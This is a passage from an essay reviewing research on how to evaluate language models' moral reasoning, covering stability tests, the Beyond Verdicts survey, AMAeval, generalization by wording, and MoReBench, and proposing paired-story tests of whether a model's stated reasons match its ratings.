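To compare the two lists, the researchers used an embedding model, which converts texts with similar meanings into similar sets of numbers. For each feature in one list, they found the most similar feature in the other, then averaged the similarity scores. Mean similarity was between 0.80 and 0.86 for all eight models, compared with about 0.61 for unrelated cases. The number of features often changed, but their content mostly seemed to stay the same. A much smaller model did far worse, which suggests that the method can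 detect failures.

However, an average can hide the error that matters most. Suppose a model lists ten features, each with a similarity of 0.85 to its closest match, and then adds one irrelevant feature with a similarity of 0.60. The average falls only to about 0.83. The method may also miss a change of direction, since "her enjoyment makes it better" and "her enjoyment makes it worse" share most of their words. Zhu and Lazar (2026) warn in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that embedding models are not sensitive to normative differences.

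The researchers acknowledge that stability is necessary but not sufficient, because a model could give the same generic list every time. Even if responding to a reason is only a matter of showing a stable pattern of answers, those answers must stay the same when irrelevant facts change and also move in the right direction when relevant facts change. This experiment tested only whether answers stay the same when irrelevant facts change.

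### What *Beyond Verdicts* would measure instead

Most earlier research did not look at reasons this closely. *Beyond Verdicts*, a paper by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar at the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, surveyed 69 studies of models' moral competence published between 2020 and 2025.

| What the studies evaluated | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Verdicts | 68 |
| Agreement with a reference standard, such as people's judgements | 52 |
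| Consistency across similar cases or repeated questions | 28 |
| Quality of reasoning or justifications | 27 |
| Ability to identify or weigh relevant features | 23 |
| Ability to notice missing information | 3 |
| Whether the justification actually led to the verdict | 0 |

With one possible exception, every study gave models cases in which someone had already selected the relevant facts. Snoswell and colleagues would prefer unfiltered material, such as records of what an AI agent saw and did during a task. With such material, a model would first have to notice that something morally important was happening.

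They also think agreement with a single correct answer is usually the wrong goal, because reasonable people disagree about many moral questions. They propose four standards: a model should reach verdicts within a reasonable range, give adequate reasons for them, treat morally similar cases consistently, and make only reasonable mistakes. The reasons it gives should also be the ones that produced the verdicts. They argue that a justification is useful only if the same considerations would bind the model equally in similar situations.

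Consistency needs to be defined carefully when the same feature can count for an act in one case and against it in another. A model is not inconsistent if it treats enjoyment as a reason for a picnic but against a beating. Someone has to decide which cases are morally similar before measuring consistency, and holists and atomists may disagree about that.

### A moral assistant with a particularist framework

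In *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) present AMAeval, a benchmark that tests whether language models could help people think through moral problems. They asked models for reasoning that takes context into account. They argue that no specific rule, such as "do not lie", holds in every situation, so a moral assistant should work out which rules apply in each one.

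The framework starts with a fixed set of abstract values, such as loyalty. In the first step, the model derives a specific precept p from a value v in a situation q:

p = ψ(q, v)

In the second, it labels the consequences of an action 1 if they satisfy the precept and 0 if they contradict it. In one example, a doctor learns that a terminally ill patient wants help to die. The value of sanctity leads to a precept about upholding life, which the doctor would contradict by helping.

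The framework can represent the reversal in the worked example. From the value of care, a model might derive "let people enjoy themselves" for a picnic and "take no pleasure in another's pain" for a beating. Enjoyment satisfies the first precept and contradicts the second. But the value of care never changes direction, because satisfying what it requires always counts in an action's favour. The framework therefore resembles the view, which Dancy doubts, that ordinary considerations can change direction while virtues always count in favour.

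Galatolo and colleagues tested 18 open models in two ways. First, the models rated reasoning that GPT-4o had generated, and the researchers compared these ratings with human ones. Then the models wrote their own reasoning, which a trained classifier marked as good or bad. In the second test, 17 of the 18 models did better at applying precepts than at deriving them. Gemma 3 12B scored highest at deriving precepts, with 80%, and scored 98% at applying them.

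Models found it harder to derive the precept, which is the step where context can change a consideration's direction. But the classifier was right on only 75% of its own test examples, so a score of 98% is hard to interpret. Galatolo and colleagues also excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so their results provide little evidence about the strongest systems in 2026. To find reversals, they would need to test the same fact in two situations and check whether it satisfied a precept in one and contradicted a precept in the other.

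### Moral training and similar wording

A model that learns mainly from the wording of its examples may fail when the same consideration appears in unfamiliar words. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* by training models on two collections of everyday moral situations, including Social Chemistry, which Delphi also used.

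They began with BERT, a small language model from 2018, and trained it to classify situations by the moral concern involved. For example, "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "Not telling my mom I smoke weed" both belong under authority, although they share almost no words. BERT learned the training examples well but did much worse on new ones. More training examples made no difference for Social Chemistry and helped only slightly with the other collection. But when BERT learned to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, it did nearly as well on new reviews as on the ones it had trained on, and more examples helped.

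The researchers then trained two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, to write moral rules of thumb and to predict judgements. They wanted to know whether each model treated a new situation like the training examples it most resembled. For a training situation x with judgement y and a new situation x′, they calculated

S = cos(h(x), h(x′)) × P(y | x)

Here h is the list of numbers inside the model after it reads a situation, cos measures how similar two such lists are, and P(y | x) measures how well the model learned the training example. The researchers then checked whether the model was more likely to give a new situation the same judgement as examples with higher S. This was true for between 91% and nearly 100% of new situations.

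Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the models generalize by similarity of language. That conclusion is stronger than the measurement supports. A model calculates its judgements from these same internal numbers, so in almost any model, situations with similar numbers will tend to get similar judgements, whatever the similarity consists of. As with Guarini's hidden layer, similar internal numbers don't show which features produced the judgement.

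Models produced better rules of thumb when they were trained to name the moral concern first. The training examples that helped them most were less similar to the new situation than those that helped most without this step, but they were usually no more likely to involve the same moral concern. This suggests that naming the concern helped without teaching the models to group cases by what mattered morally.

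The BERT experiment gives reason for caution about small models, though some of the model's errors may reflect debatable labels. Cases in which a reason reverses direction are an especially demanding test of whether a model relies on wording. "Tom enjoyed hitting the ball" and "Tom enjoyed hitting the boy" differ by one word, but Tom's enjoyment counts in favor of the first act and against the second. A model that judged new cases by their overall resemblance to old ones would tend to treat the two alike.

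### Can we trust a model's stated reasons?

A language model writes its answer in order, so a reason written after the verdict can't have influenced it. The reason could still be accurate if the same internal process produced both. But the model may simply have learned what people usually say to defend such a verdict. A reason written before the verdict can influence it, but may not.

Zhu and Lazar's results show that it may take little to name the right considerations. They started with *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a collection of dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points a good analysis should make. Zhu and Lazar asked models to write such lists, and a separate model judged how many of the philosophers' points each list included. The table compares these results with how well the models' own analyses of the same dilemmas covered the philosophers' points.

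| Model | Points covered in its list | Score for its own analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

Every model could list considerations that it left out of its own analysis. A model with 3 billion parameters also listed them almost as well as the leading models did, so a good list is weak evidence of good judgement. Part of the gap between the lists and the analyses comes from strict marking, because 44% of the philosophers' criteria were too specific by the collection's own standards. When Zhu and Lazar had those criteria rewritten, the average score for analyses by 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

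Zhu and Lazar conclude that models are better at moral reasoning than earlier results suggested, but they leave open whether models reach their judgements for the right sort of reasons. Coverage can't show whether they do, because a model could list every relevant consideration and base its verdict on only one of them, or on none.

It is therefore best to treat a stated reason as a prediction about how the verdict would change without it. If a model's stated reason for condemning an act is that the agent enjoyed causing pain, its verdict should be less harsh when only that enjoyment is removed. If the verdict doesn't change, either the stated reason made no difference or another reason was strong enough to keep the verdict the same. The second possibility is less likely with a graded rating than with a yes/no answer.

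### What a credible explanation would require

Suppose that at Ben's leaving party, Ana tells the story of his disastrous first day at work. In one context Ben laughs along, and in the other he is visibly humiliated. A researcher writes two versions of each context, one in which Ana enjoys telling the story and one in which she doesn't, and asks a model to rate what Ana does from 0 to 10.

If enjoyment reverses, it should raise the rating when Ben laughs and lower it when he is humiliated. The researcher then asks why the enjoyable version is better in one context and worse in the other. She should ask about this difference directly, because "Ben was humiliated" explains why telling the story was wrong but not why Ana's enjoyment made it worse. A credible explanation would have to:

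- mention Ana's enjoyment in both contexts
- say that it counts in favour when Ben laughs and against when he is humiliated
- give the reason for the change, such as that Ana is enjoying Ben's distress
- say what would prevent the change, such as Ana not having noticed his distress

The last two points lead to predictions about new versions of the story.

| Version of the story | What should happen |
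|---|---|
| Ben laughs along, and Ana enjoys telling the story | higher rating than without the enjoyment |
| Ben is humiliated, Ana sees it, and she enjoys telling the story | lower rating than without the enjoyment |
| Ben is humiliated, but Ana hasn't noticed, and she enjoys telling the story | no lower than without the enjoyment |
| "Enjoys it" becomes "has a wonderful time" | the same directions as before |
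| The party is on a Monday instead of a Friday | no change |
| The story doesn't mention Ben's reaction | the model asks about it before deciding how the enjoyment counts |

The researcher should collect the ratings and explanations in separate conversations, so that the model can't adjust one to fit the other. She could also give the explanations to people who haven't seen the ratings and ask them to predict how the model will rate the new versions. If they predict no better than people who have seen only the original stories and ratings, the explanations add nothing to what the ratings show.

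The third row of the table is the most revealing. If Ana's enjoyment still lowers the rating when she hasn't noticed Ben's distress, the explanation does not hold for the model, even though the model rated the original four versions correctly. The model may be reacting to any mention of pleasure close to a mention of suffering. In that case, it would also give a lower rating to a nurse who enjoys her work on a ward of people in pain.
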